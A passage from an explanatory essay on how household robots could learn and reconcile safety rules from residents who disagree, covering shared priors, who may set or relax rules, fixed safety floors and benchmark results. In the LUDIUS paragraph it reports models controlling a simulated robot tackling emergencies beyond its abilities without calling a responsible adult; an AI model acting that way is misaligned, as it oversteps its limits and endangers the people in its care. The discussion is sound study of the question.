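| Swimmer | 79% / 100% | 55% / 28% |
| Walker | 100% / 100% | 31% / 25% |

The method also recovered after the researchers deliberately mislabelled 20% of the demonstrations in the first round. These are clear improvements, though two of the four robots still broke their constraints often. Robots that move in opposite directions are far easier to tell apart than two people who differ over one drawer. Because the method attributes differences between types to their constraints, it could mistake Tom's habit of using the back door for a rule against using the front door.

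A household robot may not need to guess who is teaching it, because it can recognise faces and voices. But it still has two constraints, one from each teacher, and must choose between them when Tom sends it into the nursery while Maya is out.

### A shared core with additions for each home

A *hierarchical model* would learn from many homes without assuming that they all follow the same rules. It estimates how common each rule is across homes and uses that as the starting probability that a new home follows the rule. The residents' behaviour can then raise or lower that probability.

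Suppose 95% of homes keep drinks away from laptops and 30% keep robots out of the nursery. In the earlier mug example, one detour was about 8.4 times as likely with a ban as without one. One equally informative detour in a new home would raise the probability of the laptop rule from 95% to 99.4%, or of the nursery rule from 30% to 78%. If Tom takes his robot into his own nursery, the estimate for his home changes, but the estimates for other homes barely move.

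No study appears to have built such a model for household safety constraints, but several have built parts of one. Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018) used demonstrations of other tasks to learn which rewards are likely, so a new task needed only a few demonstrations (*Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). *Coloring Between the Lines* (2025) personalises only the choices that a robot's planning constraints leave open, which is one way to keep a core fixed.

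A core learned this way reflects what most homes do, which may not be safe. Few homes have someone with a severe peanut allergy, so a rule about chopping boards would start with a low probability even in the homes that need it most. A designer would have to add rules for rare but serious hazards by hand.

### What the disagreement is about

None of these methods records why two people behave differently. Maya and Tom might disagree about the medicine drawer for at least four reasons:

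| Kind of disagreement | Example | What data can settle | What still needs a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Maya thinks the latch keeps the toddler out, and Tom doesn't | Whether the toddler can open it | Usually little |
| Acceptable risk | Both think the robot will leave the drawer open once in 2,000 uses | The true rate | Whether that is rare enough |
| Taste | Tom dislikes the robot handling his things | How much each of them minds | Whose wishes give way, and when |
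| Authority | A carer tells the robot to open the drawer | Who is speaking | Whether a carer may do so |

Even the factual part can take a long time to settle. Confirming a failure rate below one in 2,000 would take about 6,000 uses without a failure, and a family will have to choose a rule long before then.

The right way to settle a dispute depends on what it is about. *Robots as Mediators to Resolve Multi-User Preference Conflicts* (Civit, Stower and colleagues, 2024) lists nine things a robot could do when two users disagree, including waiting, choosing at random, following an expert, taking turns, and talking to everyone until they agree. Taking turns is a fair way to choose the music, but keeping the medicine drawer shut only on alternate days would put the toddler at risk on the days in between.

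Their own example mixes several kinds of disagreement. A nutritionist tells a home robot that its user should have less sugar, and the user then asks for a soda. The nutritionist probably knows more about sugar's effects, but that doesn't give them authority over what another adult drinks. The robot could offer water and explain why. If the user still wants the soda, data about sugar can't determine whether the robot should bring it.

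### Who may set or relax a rule

Tsai and colleagues argue that a homeowner's restriction, a guest's request, a warning label and a model's own inference should not carry equal authority, even though all may reach the robot as language. They propose storing each protection separately from the task, along with who set it and who may change it. If the homeowner has put a room off limits, a guest's request to fetch something from it doesn't lift that restriction. They also propose keeping exceptions narrow, so that permission to enter one room doesn't weaken any other rule. They have not tested this design, and they leave open whether a robot's model would keep protections and task instructions separate after further training.

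The simplest way to handle conflicting rules is to rank the people who give them. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) tests whether language models can follow the higher-ranked user when instructions conflict. Ranks are usually clear in a company. For homes, Open Roboethics Institute's *Should a home robot follow what the mom says?* describes a student design from a 2021 competition. The robot followed the mother's priorities and wouldn't deliver alcohol while she was out. Robohub's *Should ownership influence the decision-making of a care robot?* (2015) raises a harder case, since the patient, a hospital or a worried relative may have bought the robot, and paying for it seems a poor reason to let someone decide what risks another person runs.

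Adding a rule should probably take less authority than removing one. A guest with an allergy should be able to have the robot wash the chopping board, and a child should be able to make the robot stop. But a new rule can hurt someone if it blocks their care, so a child shouldn't be able to ban the robot from bringing a grandparent's pills.

### A fixed floor, household control or a question

One position is that some limits should hold in every home, whatever the residents want. The best reason is that the person who relaxes a rule is often not the person who gets hurt. A parent in a hurry may accept a small risk of a scald on behalf of a toddler who cannot agree to it. In *LEASH* (2026), a safety system for robot planners, a user's approval does not override the hard constraints. The system also instructs the planner to look for a safer way to do an acceptable task before refusing it.

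A floor shared by every home is hard to write, however, because it has to vary with the task. Wu, Tong and colleagues' caregiving robot must stay at least 10 centimetres from people when it cuts food with a knife, but the same limit would make it impossible to bathe anyone. A mistake in the floor would also affect every home at once.

Supporters of household control can answer that residents know things manufacturers don't, for example that the laptop is broken or that the dog bolts when the robot comes near. Residents also live with the results, and adults normally decide what risks to take in their own homes.

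People do seem to want this control. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *It's like a pet... but my pet doesn't collect data about me*, asked 36 people from 15 households to design rules for a shared robot. Nearly all the households wanted to limit where or when it could operate, and several people proposed a guest mode with fewer permissions. But some households could not agree on which rooms it could enter. In one family, a parent suggested sending the robot to check on the children, and the 11-year-old replied that they would tell it to turn off. The parent could see the two of them "going back and forth". Letting the household decide gives a robot little guidance when its members disagree like this. The study was about privacy, and the participants met the robot only once, in a lab, so their views on physical danger may differ.

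The remaining option is for the robot to ask when rules conflict. Nobody then has to settle every possible dispute in advance, and the robot may learn that the residents disagreed only about a latch. The main drawback, besides the interruption, is that the answer may depend on who is in the room.

*LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested models controlling a simulated household robot in 750 episodes. Every model did worst on the episodes about handling several people at once. GPT-6 Astra, the best model overall, passed 77% of those, compared with 92% of the episodes with an older married couple. In the safety episodes, models most often failed by tackling an emergency beyond the robot's abilities without calling a responsible adult.

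The models were better at following house rules they were given. When Kim, Lee and colleagues reversed some customs, for example by having the robot serve children before elders, models that had passed under the original rule passed under the reversed one in 56 of 57 cases. This is encouraging for household control, but a model that follows a reversed custom might also follow a dangerous house rule, which is an argument for minimum safety rules that households can't override.

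The three positions fit different disputes. A fixed floor makes most sense for severe harm to people who haven't agreed to the risk, while household control suits matters of taste and damage to the residents' own things. Asking suits cases where the robot doesn't know which kind of dispute it faces. While it waits for an answer, it can follow the stricter rule if that is safe. If a carer asks for the fever medicine at two in the morning, the robot can stay out of both the drawer and the nursery, but it should tell the carer where the medicine is and wake one of the parents.
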